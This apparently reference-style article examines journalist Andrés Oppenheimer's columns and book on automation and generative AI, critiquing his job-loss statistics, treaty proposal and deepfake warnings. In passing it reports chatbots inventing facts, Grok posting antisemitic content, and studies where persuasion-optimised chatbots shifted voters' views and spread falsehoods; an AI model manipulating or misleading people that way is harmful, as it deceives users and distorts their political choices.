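# Andrés Oppenheimer on ChatGPT and generative AI: his columns and broadcasts since 2022

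## Who Oppenheimer is and what his 2018 book argued

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a syndicated foreign-affairs column for the Miami Herald and hosts "Oppenheimer Presenta", a weekly interview programme on CNN en Español and his own YouTube channel. Newspapers across Latin America carry the column, including La Nación in Argentina, El Mercurio in Chile, El Comercio in Peru, Reforma in Mexico and O Estado de S. Paulo in Brazil. He moved from Buenos Aires to the United States in 1976, worked for the Associated Press in New York and later reported for the Herald from Mexico, Colombia and Central America. In 1987 he shared a Pulitzer Prize with the Herald team that uncovered the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran. His early books are about Cuba and Mexico, and his later ones are mostly about innovation, education, work and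 happiness.

Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also written and broadcast about generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, sound or code. ChatGPT is a generative AI chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary conversation.

AI takes up a small part of his output. The Miami Herald's author page lists 22 of his columns between 17 September 2025 and 4 March 2026. Only one, a September column on AI-powered schools in Florida, has AI in its headline, while 17 have Trump, Venezuela or Cuba. Headlines are a rough measure, and these were months of crisis between Washington and Caracas, but the proportion fits a foreign-affairs columnist who occasionally writes about AI.

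Oppenheimer's longest treatment of machines and work, *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (2018), appeared four years before ChatGPT. Vintage Español published it in New York and Debate in Mexico. The title means roughly "every man for himself". Penguin Random House dates Ezra E. Fitz's English translation, *The Robots Are Coming!*, to 30 April 2019. Some lists put the English edition in 2018, probably because the copyright in the original text dates from that year. In the Spanish prologue, Oppenheimer writes that the disappearance of jobs is increasing exponentially. In the English one, he says only that growing numbers of jobs are disappearing, and he adds a warning against taking comfort from the low American unemployment of 2018.

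Oppenheimer had already raised this theme in *La amenaza de los robots* (2015), a column defending President Obama's proposed Trans-Pacific trade agreement. He argued that the greatest threat to employment worldwide would come from robots, not cheap imports. In the book's prologue, he similarly writes that Donald Trump won in 2016 partly by blaming undocumented migrants for lost jobs and low wages, when the real cause was automation.

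### The 47% estimate

Oppenheimer opens the book with a University of Oxford study's forecast that 47% of American jobs were at risk of replacement by robots and intelligent computers within 15 or 20 years. He says he had not been able to stop thinking about that figure. He began his research in Oxford, interviewing the study's two authors, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. He also cites other alarming figures from the press and consultants. McKinsey, for instance, had warned that new technology would put between 110 and 140 million office workers and professionals out of work by 2025.

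The Oxford figure measured only how much US employment was in occupations that a statistical model rated as likely to be automatable. For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 of 702 US occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of each job, assuming that the necessary data existed. They then trained a model to relate those labels to nine characteristics they considered hard for machines, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others, which a US government database records for each occupation. The model gave every occupation a probability of computerisation. Occupations scoring above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they accounted for 47% of US employment, or about 65 million jobs.

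The 47% is the share of existing jobs in occupations that machines might technically be able to take over, "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." Five years later, in *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they repeated the point more bluntly, calling the study an estimate of exposure that "wasn't even a prediction".

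Oppenheimer describes the study's 47% figure inconsistently. In the first sentence of the prologue, he includes both "at risk" and "United States". Three pages later, he writes that the same study found that 47% of current jobs will disappear in the coming years, without naming a country or saying "could". He returns to "could" in chapter 1. The English edition keeps the unqualified version, and Portal Automotriz (2019) reported that he told Mexican industrialists in a 2019 speech that the 47% of jobs "were going to disappear" within 15 years. This is a real error because it turns an upper limit on what technology might do into a forecast of what employers will do.

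He also cites the study for a claim it does not support. He writes that its publication made lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists discover that their own jobs might vanish in whole or in part. But Frey and Osborne placed most jobs in health care, education, business, finance, the arts and the media in the low-risk group. They also rated lawyers as low risk, though not paralegals, and found that risk generally fell as pay and education rose. Oppenheimer's case that professionals are vulnerable therefore has to rest on his own reporting.

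The 47% figure is contested even as a measure of exposure. Researchers at the University of Mannheim estimated 9%, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated 14%, with another 32% of jobs likely to change substantially. Both used data on individual workers, whose tasks can differ within one occupation. Osborne and Frey replied that truck drivers do not differ from one another nearly enough to explain a gap between 14% and 47%. They also objected that the Mannheim model used a worker's sex, education and income to estimate how automatable the job was.

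Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, re-examined the hand-labelling in *Behind the headline number*. They point out that the Oxford group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though much of that work consists of interpreting records and giving advice. They then compared the predictions with changes in US employment by occupation from 2013 to 2018. Once they had sorted jobs by the usual categories, routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, the Oxford probabilities did not improve the forecast. Five years is a short test of a claim about one or two decades, but the result weakens the case for the number on which Oppenheimer based his book.

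### The occupations

From Oxford he went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. He says he travelled to research centres, interviewed the leading "gurus" and drew his own conclusions. According to a synopsis by the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica, a Mexican state education office, most chapters of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* each cover a group of occupations. These include journalists, shop and restaurant staff, bankers, lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers, factory workers, drivers, actors, musicians and athletes.

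Oppenheimer discusses journalism first and treats it as one of the most threatened professions. The number of American reporters, correspondents and editors had fallen from 66,000 to 41,000 in a decade, and in 2016 the Washington Post had used a program called Heliograf to write election stories. The job losses have more to do with free news on the internet than with machines that write, as Oppenheimer acknowledges. In banking, he plays down the humanoid receptionist that greeted him at a Tokyo branch and thinks the larger danger to staff is that customers move online and branches close.

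The chapters on the professions mostly describe machines taking over part of a job. Daniel Kraft, a physician at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution focused on fast-moving technologies, told Oppenheimer that dermatology and radiology would change most. In the book's account, psychiatrists and psychologists are among the safest, while teachers lose the role of passing on knowledge and become motivators and moral guides. An example from the law now looks more telling than the robots. In 2016 the firm DLA Piper brought in software from Kira Systems to analyse corporate contracts and suggest corrections, which newly hired young lawyers had done until then.

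The evidence in *The Robots Are Coming!* is vivid but uneven. Much of it comes from demonstrations by people with something to sell. Kirkus Reviews, in a favourable notice, mentions a Japanese hotel where the automation only partly worked and a television interview with a robot Einstein that kept malfunctioning. Oppenheimer also visited Eatsa, an automated restaurant in San Francisco. Osborne and Frey cite the same chain as proof that their model correctly classified waiters' jobs as automatable. One chain shows that automation is possible, but not how many waiters will lose their jobs.

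### Why he expected Latin America to fare worse

Most of the book's forecasts concern rich countries, but Oppenheimer writes that, contrary to what many people believe, the countries most threatened by automation will be many developing countries in Latin America and South Asia, not the United States, Germany or Japan. *¿Por qué la IA generará una crisis del empleo en América Latina?* (García Marengo, 2023) uses this passage as an epigraph.

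One of his reasons, which he gave the Mexican industrialists in 2019, is that robots first take over repetitive manual tasks in car plants and textile mills, so China and Mexico stand to lose more than economies that depend mainly on services. Cheap labour also offers less and less protection. Americas Quarterly's *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, based on an interview with him, cites an estimate by the consultants Bain & Company that an industrial robot cost the equivalent of 5.3 years of a worker's salary in 2010 and 1.5 years' in 2016.

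His other reason is lack of preparation. Mexico had 36 industrial robots per 10,000 workers against China's 97, and he expected China to buy 210,000 more in 2019 and Mexico 6,000. Frey told him that South America had not invested in new technology and education during its commodity boom. Oppenheimer found presidents barely aware of the problem and told Americas Quarterly that he could count on one hand those who knew what he was talking about. Argentina's Mauricio Macri had been pleased by a $20 million investment in a new brewery until he learned that it would employ 22 people.

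These reasons conflict unless one separates two ways of losing work, both of which Oppenheimer fears. A Mexican factory that buys robots needs fewer people, but one that buys none may lose its orders to a Chinese competitor that did. He raised the second worry again in a 2025 column on the region's spending on AI.

Oppenheimer's argument is weakest on the pace of automation. Employers automate when it saves them money, which happens later where wages are low, and this is one of the considerations that Frey and Osborne left out of their estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations expected automation in Mexico to go more slowly for that reason, and because the population is young. Rodríguez, in *La automatización global será un tsunami para los trabajadores de América Latina*, reports a World Bank estimate that 75% of jobs in Guatemala and El Salvador could disappear, but also the Inter-American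 Development Bank's caution that high initial costs may make the change unprofitable. The bank's own *El impacto de la automatización más allá de las fronteras* reports that the use of robots in the United States had a positive effect on Mexico, possibly because more productive American factories buy more Mexican parts. Oppenheimer had good grounds for saying that the region was badly prepared. His claim that it would suffer more than rich countries was a plausible guess, but some of the evidence on Mexico, his favourite example, pointed the other way.

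### Remedies and the optimistic ending

Oppenheimer presents the general argument as a debate between techno-pessimists and techno-optimists, who expect new technology to create more jobs than it destroys. The main pessimist is Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who wrote *Rise of the Robots* and believes that intelligent machines will eliminate far more jobs than before. Oppenheimer challenged him with the optimists' argument that poverty had fallen while technology accelerated and that people had been working fewer hours for generations. The optimists include José Luis Cordeiro, a Venezuelan futurist who is not worried about what the jobs of the future will be.

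The optimists' favourite precedent is the cash machine, which moved bank tellers on to selling loans and dealing with customers rather than replacing them. They also reject comparisons of Google's 55,000 employees with the 758,000 AT&T once had, because these leave out the jobs Google creates indirectly. The same objection applies to Oppenheimer's own prologue, in which Instagram, with 13 employees, displaces Kodak, with 140,000.

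Oppenheimer places himself between optimists and pessimists about technology, but closer to the optimists. Penguin Random House's page for the Spanish edition, *Sálvese quien pueda*, describes him as a self-declared "cautious optimist" who expects technology to change what a job is without necessarily causing mass unemployment. "In the long term, I am a techno-optimist," he told Americas Quarterly; "the problem will be the short term."

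His remedies are for that short term. He advises people to keep learning all their lives, find work they feel strongly about and have a plan B. He thinks schools should put less weight on facts and more on curiosity, teamwork and ethics, and universities should serve people of all ages. For those who still find no work, he considers a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He reports that many economists think Latin America could afford one because its governments already spend more on universal subsidies for electricity, water and transport. Critics predict that it would lead to idleness and drinking. Oppenheimer suggests asking recipients for community service in return, such as five hours a week cleaning a park or tutoring a child who has fallen behind in mathematics. In a March 2019 Herald column, he passed on the advice that governments should protect people, not jobs.

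*The Robots Are Coming!* ends optimistically, with Oppenheimer predicting that after some difficult years, countries will work out how to support or retrain people displaced by machines, working hours will keep falling, and jobs will be less dull. The New York Journal of Books praised the reporting but found little evidence for this conclusion and noted that he interviewed few workers. Publishers Weekly was harsher in its 2018 review, calling the book "breezy, superficial" and complaining that he made light of the upheaval that would follow if a whole occupation such as truck driving disappeared with no obvious replacement.

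The criticism is fair. Oppenheimer is optimistic about the long term because, he argues, technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. But he himself says in the prologue that there is no guarantee this will continue, because automation and artificial intelligence are advancing faster than earlier technologies did. He sets that doubt aside in the closing chapter without explaining why, and by 2025 he was saying that he had become less optimistic.

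## ChatGPT's errors, misinformation and the call for a global agreement

In a column of 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Oppenheimer called it the most transformative event to expect that year. He had spent two weeks trying it and found it "both amazing and dangerous". It had invented an interview between him and Vladimir Putin, but it gave an answer he found surprisingly good when he asked whether any race was superior.

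Oppenheimer expected factual errors to become less common and thought fake news and incitement were more dangerous. He argued that even if ChatGPT behaved well, a future competitor might serve racists or neo-Nazis. He therefore called for a global agreement modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He also predicted that ChatGPT would change people's jobs and that tests in class would replace homework.

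To show how much ChatGPT mattered, Oppenheimer cited Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Vivek Wadhwa, an academic and technology entrepreneur. Summers had ranked ChatGPT with the printing press, electricity, the wheel and fire. But in *Artificial intelligence chatbots*, a commentary that Fortune published 16 days before Oppenheimer's column, Wadhwa (2022) named Summers as an example of an expert whom ChatGPT's realistic answers had fooled. Wadhwa did agree that chatbots were the breakthrough of 2022. He also disclosed that ChatGPT had written more than 70% of his article from his notes and queries, so the chatbot may have written the remark about Summers.

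Neither man had much evidence after a few weeks, but the prediction held up. Marcus and Reuel soon described ChatGPT, in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, as the fastest-growing consumer internet application of all time.

### The interview with Putin

ChatGPT writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and the version Oppenheimer tried did not look facts up. Because a meeting with Putin would fit the biography of a columnist who interviews presidents, a sentence describing such a meeting can be likely even if it is false.

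Other writers had the same experience. Wadhwa's son asked a version of OpenAI's software for details about the family, and it said his father was married to Ritu, a Microsoft executive, and had three children. In fact, Wadhwa has two sons, and his wife, Tavinder, had died three years earlier. Asked again, the software named a different wife. If it had been copying a mistake from a website, it would probably have repeated the mistake. Instead, it made up a new answer each time, which left Wadhwa with no source to correct. Vara, in *One Year In and ChatGPT Already Has Us Doing Its Bidding*, recalls that ChatGPT gave her the wrong birthplace and two journalism awards she had never won.

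Experts already disagreed about whether such errors would go away. Wadhwa thought developers would surely deal with them over the next few years, although he called them a deep flaw of all machine learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and AI researcher whom Wadhwa quotes, considered these systems inherently unreliable and gave the example of a chatbot explaining why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk.

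Oppenheimer sided with the optimists, and chatbots have since become far more capable, partly because many can now search the web. But they still make serious mistakes. In January 2026, on the morning that US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, and Perplexity, a search service that advertises accurate real-time answers, also got it wrong. ChatGPT had made the opposite mistake in 2023, when it told Oppenheimer about an event that never took place. A single question on a chaotic morning can't establish how often chatbots err, but it shows that the problem remained three years later.

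Accuracy also depends on the developer's goals. El Cronista's *Un estudio revela que la IA puede influir en la elección* describes two studies, published in Nature and Science, that tested chatbots on more than 77,000 people in four countries. Chatbots optimised for persuasion changed people's political opinions significantly and sometimes spread false information. Oppenheimer treated errors as a technical fault that would become less common and propaganda as a separate danger that would grow. These results suggest that the two are connected, since making a chatbot more persuasive may also make it less truthful.

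### A good answer about race, and Grok

Oppenheimer asked ChatGPT one direct question about race, and one sensible reply does not show what a chatbot will write for someone who rephrases the question or keeps pushing. But he drew a sound conclusion from it. ChatGPT had learned from a huge body of human writing, which includes plenty of racism, so a good answer reflected choices OpenAI had made in training it, and another company could make different ones.

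In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X. This is the closest case to what Oppenheimer feared, and it supports his view that one company's restraint does not bind its competitors. But he had imagined a product for racists, whereas Grok was a general-purpose chatbot on one of the world's largest social networks, where people who had never looked for such material could see it.

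The Grok incident also raises a problem for Oppenheimer's proposed global agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries, including the United States, keep nuclear weapons. An AI treaty modeled on it would almost certainly let American companies, including xAI, keep building chatbots. Preventing another such incident would require rules on how companies test and supervise their products, which governments can write without a treaty.

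### Deepfakes and the broadcasts

A few months after the January column, Oppenheimer wrote about deepfakes, realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. *Real-looking fake videos are about to sow chaos*, evidently from the spring of 2023, begins with a YouTube channel called House of News. Its American-looking newscasters said that reports of Venezuela's economic crisis were exaggerated and linked the opposition leader Juan Guaidó to a $152 million corruption case. The newscasters were avatars made with software from Synthesia, a London company. Oppenheimer writes that the videos got hundreds of thousands of views and that many Venezuelans believed them, though he gives no evidence for the second claim.

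Other reporting confirms the main facts. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Venezuelan state television had broadcast the videos. *Venezuela, China, Biden and aliens*, an AFP report in The News International, said that Synthesia alerted YouTube, which took down the channel's content. Maduro bristled at the suggestion that his government was responsible, saying, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence," before imitating a robot.

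Oppenheimer's expert in this column is Rony Abovitz, who founded the augmented-reality firm Magic Leap. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Abovitz had refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He was 90% confident that by the end of 2023 there would be fake videos, photos and texts that even experts could not recognise as fake, and 70% confident that there would be by the end of the summer. He wanted photographers to certify their pictures on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that is hard to alter, and governments to set up AI safety agencies like those for food, cars and aviation. Oppenheimer tells his readers that Abovitz was working on a start-up for the safe use of AI, which gave him a commercial interest in the matter.

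Oppenheimer agreed with him that "we are at war" with fake news. He worried that three kids in a garage might start a real war with a fake video, and he called for watermarks or content labels. He did not mention the treaty. Labels are more modest than a global agreement but suit the problem much better, because they deal with the content itself and a single country can require them.

Few written records of his broadcasts on AI in general exist, and they are short descriptions, not transcripts. Oppenheimer Presenta's *Artificial intelligence will be able to manipulate us politically*, a notice on the MIT Media Lab website, mentions three unnamed experts who discussed whether AI would harm democracy. Video Highlight's *El futuro de Chat GPT y la Inteligencia Artificial* is a machine-generated summary of a programme marking ChatGPT's first six months. The programme is probably his, since it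 opens with his book. The guests were Rebeca Hwang, a technology investor born in South Korea and raised in Argentina, and Alejandra Mustakis, a Chilean entrepreneur whose company monitors pipelines with drones.

If the summary is reliable, the conversation was more hopeful than his columns. It covered medicine, music, schools and work, and the main advice was to work with the tools rather than resist them. There was some concern that people who rely on virtual assistants might lose social skills. The summary's only point about misinformation is a recommendation to give children varied sources so that they learn to think critically.

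### What happened in the 2024 elections

Many people shared Oppenheimer's alarm in 2023. Elections were due the following year in 64 countries with about half the world's population, and Diálogo Político's *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones* (2025) reports that warnings about deepfakes multiplied as voting approached. Newsweek said deepfakes could destroy the 2024 election. Marcus and Reuel reported that many AI experts feared a "tsunami of misinformation".

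The best evidence on Latin America is much less alarming. Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) studied Mexico's general election of June 2024 and Brazil's municipal elections that October for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, draws on news coverage, earlier reports and a Brazilian university foundation's monitoring of social media. They found isolated and mostly experimental uses of generative AI, which "probably had little impact on the final results".

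Some of the fakes were political, such as a video of Claudia Sheinbaum, who won the Mexican presidency, speaking Russian in front of communist symbols. But several of the most prominent were scams in which Sheinbaum or President López Obrador appeared to recommend an investment scheme. In São Paulo, a would-be candidate for mayor put her opponent's face on Ken in a clip from the Barbie film, as a joke that fooled nobody. The attacks on women were nastier. Someone circulated an image of the Mexican senator Andrea Chávez's face on another person's half-naked body, and deepfakes in Brazil showed female candidates in explicit scenes. Oppenheimer concentrated on fakes that deceive and overlooked the harm done by images like these, which are meant to humiliate and can do so even when viewers know they are fake.

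Abovitz's forecast did come true in one respect. A candidate for mayor of Fortaleza said that his opponent's team had fabricated a recording in which he seemed to endorse bribery and vote buying, and experts could not tell whether he was right. The same thing happened in Mexico with a recording of the politician Martí Batres. Oppenheimer had warned that people would believe fake recordings, but these cases suggest that politicians can now also dismiss genuine ones.

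Becker Castellaro and colleagues attribute the limited effect partly to the novelty of the technology, but mainly to how propaganda works. False material has always been harder to spread than to make, because it needs a way to reach people and an audience that wants to believe it. Such audiences tend to be strongly partisan already and to distrust institutions. House of News fits this account, since it had help from a state television channel. Oppenheimer's three kids in a garage could make the video, but they wouldn't have a television channel to help spread it.

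Brazil's Superior Electoral Court also tried something close to the labels he wanted, requiring campaigns to label AI-generated content. The researchers think its rules probably reduced some of the risk, but local courts applied them inconsistently. The court in São Paulo allowed the Ken video as free speech, while others banned all deepfakes, even labeled ones.

This does not prove him wrong about the longer term. The researchers say that isolating AI's effect on an election would be nearly impossible, and they expect that effect to grow. Fundação FHC's *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (2026) likewise describes the risks of AI-driven political communication as grave but years or decades away. The experiments with persuasive chatbots are a reason to take the January column more seriously than the one on deepfakes, because they concern what a chatbot tells people in conversation.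 But they do not show that chatbots change election results, and his prediction of imminent chaos was wrong for the two Latin American countries that researchers have studied most closely.

### Would a treaty like the nuclear one work?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. This system depends on plutonium and enriched uranium being scarce, hard to make and possible to count.

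Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear technology. A trained model is software, so people can copy it indefinitely, and many advanced models are at least partly open for anyone to download and modify. AI also has countless ordinary uses, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so it is hard to decide where a treaty should set limits.

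Supporters of the comparison answer that advanced AI does have a scarce ingredient, the chips used to train it. Nvidia dominates the design of the best chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, that Chinese firms may catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. A reader who took part in the non-proliferation negotiations of the 1970s and 1980s objected in a comment on their article that control of nuclear material is imperfect too, since nine countries now have the bomb. The objection is fair, because a treaty can be useful even if it is imperfect.

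The argument about chips gives Oppenheimer little support, though, because it concerns the most powerful systems. According to El Cronista, the persuasion studies found that even small or open-source models could influence how people intended to vote. A neo-Nazi group could adapt such a model without a large stock of advanced chips.

A more basic difficulty with his proposal is that the nuclear treaty limits what countries possess, while he was worried about what chatbots would say. Governments do not agree on what counts as fake news or incitement the way they can agree on what plutonium is. Maduro's government and others that call unwelcome reporting fake would have had seats at the negotiations. An agreement on permitted speech might be too vague to matter, or it might give such governments an excuse for censorship.

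The case for an international agency is stronger than the case for a treaty on possession. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a guide, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a body on that scale. Marcus and Reuel, who cite misinformation among their reasons, are closest to Oppenheimer. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on organisations that set common standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) prefers the 2015 climate accord as a model because it is more flexible than a classic treaty and includes voluntary commitments.

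No agreement comparable to the Non-Proliferation Treaty appears to exist in late 2026. OODA Loop lists several smaller steps from the year of Oppenheimer's column. The G7 countries issued a non-binding code of conduct for AI developers, 28 countries pledged at a summit in Britain to cooperate on AI risks, and the United States and China agreed to talk about military uses. The European Union reached a political deal on its AI Act, which is binding but regional. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, but it does not restrict who may have the technology.

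The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a global agreement, have not moved closer to one. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* observed in June 2026 that they were not trying to control the race between them. Oppenheimer seems to have dropped the idea. The only AI headline on the Miami Herald's list of his recent columns is about schools, not regulation or misinformation.

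## Jobs: why he became less optimistic

In his May 2025 column *AI may cause a college graduate job crisis*, Oppenheimer argued that AI threatens recent graduates more than experienced professionals. He wrote that most graduates start out doing repetitive research and number-crunching, the work AI does best. He thought an unemployment crisis among them was very close. The column is his fullest treatment of AI and work since ChatGPT's release, and in it he admits he has lost some of the optimism of his 2018 book.

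Many American journalists were warning of the same crisis. In *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, Waldron traces most of their stories to an April 2025 report by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a later one by the consultancy Oxford Economics.

### The figures on graduates

Oppenheimer's main statistic comes from the New York Fed. Between September 2022 and early 2025, unemployment among American college graduates rose by 30%, from 2% to 2.6%, while general unemployment rose by 18%, from 3.4% to 4%. Both rates rose by 0.6 percentage points, so the percentage increase was larger for graduates only because their rate started lower.

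Another problem with these figures is that they cover graduates of all ages, most of whom have been working for years, so they mainly describe the professionals he considers safe. The New York Fed publishes a separate rate for graduates aged 22 to 27, which Fox Business' *Recent graduates facing 'deteriorated' labor market* puts at 5.8% in early 2025, compared with 2.7% for all graduates.

That 5.8% would have supported his argument better, since it was well above the general rate of 4%, but it would not have shown that AI was responsible. Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, points out that recent graduates have had higher unemployment than workers in general since October 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Oppenheimer's comparison starts two months before ChatGPT's release, so it includes some of the slowdown already under way.

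His second source, the research institute of the payroll company ADP, has the same problem with dates. He quotes it as saying that finding a job had become harder for young graduates. That wording is close to the title of Hanowell's report *Finding a job has gotten harder*, which does not mention AI. Hanowell analysed the records of more than 16 million people at 31,000 American employers up to May 2024. Hiring for jobs that usually require a bachelor's degree had fallen most steeply since mid-2022, again before ChatGPT, and had followed a similar path for workers in their twenties and for workers of all ages. Yet employment in those jobs had grown faster than in others since 2019, because even fewer people were leaving them.

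Oppenheimer adds that student enrolment had fallen in recent years, so an oversupply of graduates could not be the cause. That still leaves several other explanations, including high interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

Only his third source is about AI. He writes that 63% of 3,000 executives surveyed by LinkedIn agreed that AI would eventually eliminate entry-level employees' jobs. According to HR Grapevine (2025), however, the executives expected AI to take over many of the repetitive tasks given to entry-level staff. A junior accountant who no longer copies figures between spreadsheets may still have a job, and possibly a better one. Oppenheimer made a similar mistake in the book when he treated the Oxford estimate of what machines might do as a forecast of jobs that would disappear.

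An HR Grapevine article gives the same 30% and 18% alongside the survey and quotes Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, so Oppenheimer may have taken all these figures from LinkedIn. Raman had recently warned in the New York Times that the bottom rung of the career ladder was breaking. But *AI is ‘breaking’ entry-level jobs that Gen Z workers need* (Ma, 2025) reports that he also said executives still wanted young people's ideas and that AI had freed some junior staff for more advanced work. Raman later said on the podcast Masters of Scale that the end of the traditional career ladder was a good thing.

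### What Acemoglu told him

Oppenheimer also interviewed Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. Acemoglu did not expect experienced lawyers, accountants, doctors, teachers or journalists to lose their jobs to AI for at least ten years, and said he would not want an AI to represent him in court. He thought AI would handle parts of these jobs, but that much of the rest depends on knowledge people gain from experience and cannot easily write down. A doctor, for instance, learns from how patients describe their pain and how they react to touch.

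When Oppenheimer asked about young people, Acemoglu said he was worried. He advised them to excel at something specialised, so that they would be a partner for AI and "not a target", and to stay flexible because technology would keep changing their work. He partly blamed graduate unemployment on the small group of people who control the technology industry. In his view, they were building AI to help companies cut jobs when they could have focused on making workers more productive and creating new work.

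This complaint rests on a theory of automation that Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people for it. Two things can make up for the loss. If the machine cuts costs sharply, the product becomes cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the firm needs more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. New technology can also create new tasks, as the computer did for programmers. Demand for workers grows only if these gains outweigh the loss.

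The size of the saving therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a firm pays someone $100 to do a task. A machine that does it for $95 displaces that person just as one that does it for $20 would, but it saves the firm $5 instead of $80, which leaves little for lower prices or expansion. Acemoglu calls automation with such small savings "so-so automation", and he fears that much of AI will be like that.

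He does not think the outcome is inevitable. UNAM's *Estados Unidos va hacia una tormenta económica*, a summary of an article he wrote in October 2024, says he expected AI and an ageing population to raise productivity and wages if Americans managed them well, and to leave a shortage of good jobs if they did not. There is some evidence for his worry. In research cited by Steele (2024), he and his colleagues found that firms exposed to AI hired more AI specialists but cut back on other recruitment. Steele contrasts this with the view of David Autor, another MIT economist, that AI could narrow differences in pay by helping weaker workers most. In call centres, for example, the least skilled staff had gained the most from an AI assistant.

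Acemoglu's distinction between useful and merely cheap automation is the most valuable idea in the column. His criticism of the industry is less well supported, because employers also decide whether to use a tool to replace people or to help them, and in May 2025 nobody had shown how much of the graduates' trouble was due to AI.

The column leaves out how sceptical Acemoglu was about AI in general. *MIT economist says AI can only handle 5% of jobs* (2024) reports his calculation that AI would replace or heavily assist just 5% of jobs within a decade. This estimate is hard to reconcile with an imminent unemployment crisis, unless most of the 5% are beginners' jobs. His reassurance to experienced professionals depends on the same low estimate of AI's future abilities. He was judging the models of 2025 and their likely successors. AI has advanced a good deal since, so his ten-year forecast looks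 less certain now.

### What changed in Oppenheimer's view

In the column, Oppenheimer says that in 2018 he was a "cautious techno-optimist" who tended to believe the technology industry's claim that new inventions always create more jobs than they destroy. "But now? I'm not so sure," he writes, crediting Acemoglu and other experts he had spoken to in recent months.

He had sounded more cheerful in late 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Universidad de Guadalajara's *De nada sirve que trabajemos toda la vida* reports on a talk about the book that he gave to a thousand young people at the city's book fair. He said automation would eliminate more and more jobs, but that work in health, nutrition, fitness and wellbeing would survive because people live longer. He repeated the book's forecast about teachers and its advice on lifelong study, told them to expect more part-time and freelance work,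 and said that having a passion mattered more than his ranking of future jobs. He also said that optimism did not guarantee success, but pessimism guaranteed paralysis. The talk was partly about happiness, so it is a better record of his advice than of his forecasts. According to Video Highlight, his 2023 broadcast with Rebeca Hwang also dealt with lost jobs.

In 2018 he was confident about the long term and worried about the transition, but by 2025 he doubted the long term as well. This was a modest shift, because he had already warned in the book's prologue that technology might not go on creating enough jobs. He changed his mind more about who is at risk. In the book he warned professionals in general, but in the column he tells experienced professionals that they are probably safe and beginners that they are not. The book already included an example of software replacing beginners' work,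 the contract software at DLA Piper that did the work of new lawyers.

The graduate figures can't justify his new doubt about the long term, because he had already predicted a difficult few years for young people in 2018, when he was still an optimist. The forecast that had most alarmed him, the Oxford study's 47%, had not come true so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), published by the National Academies in the same year as his column, cited that figure and observed that "no such occupational apocalypse has come to pass". The Oxford researchers had given accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% probability of computerisation, yet decades of software had not reduced employment in those services.

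### Ford's assembly line and the supermarket checkout

Oppenheimer defends his change of mind by comparing Henry Ford's assembly line with automated supermarket checkouts. The assembly line put carriage makers and stable hands out of work, but it led to new industries that built roads, bridges, tyres and car parts. When a supermarket replaces a cashier with an automated checkout, he writes, the job usually just disappears.

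The comparison is unfair because he counts jobs across the whole economy over several decades for Ford, but only the immediate effect in one shop for the checkout machine. People have to make, install and repair the machines. If the supermarket uses its savings to cut prices, customers have more to spend on other things, and if it keeps the money, its owners can spend or invest it. Either way, some of the savings pay for work elsewhere, though nobody can trace those particular jobs to a checkout machine.

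The economist Adam Ozimek observes that cashier jobs still exist despite self-checkout, and that millions of Americans still work as waiters because customers like a human touch, according to a newspaper column that Currier (2026) quotes on a management blog.

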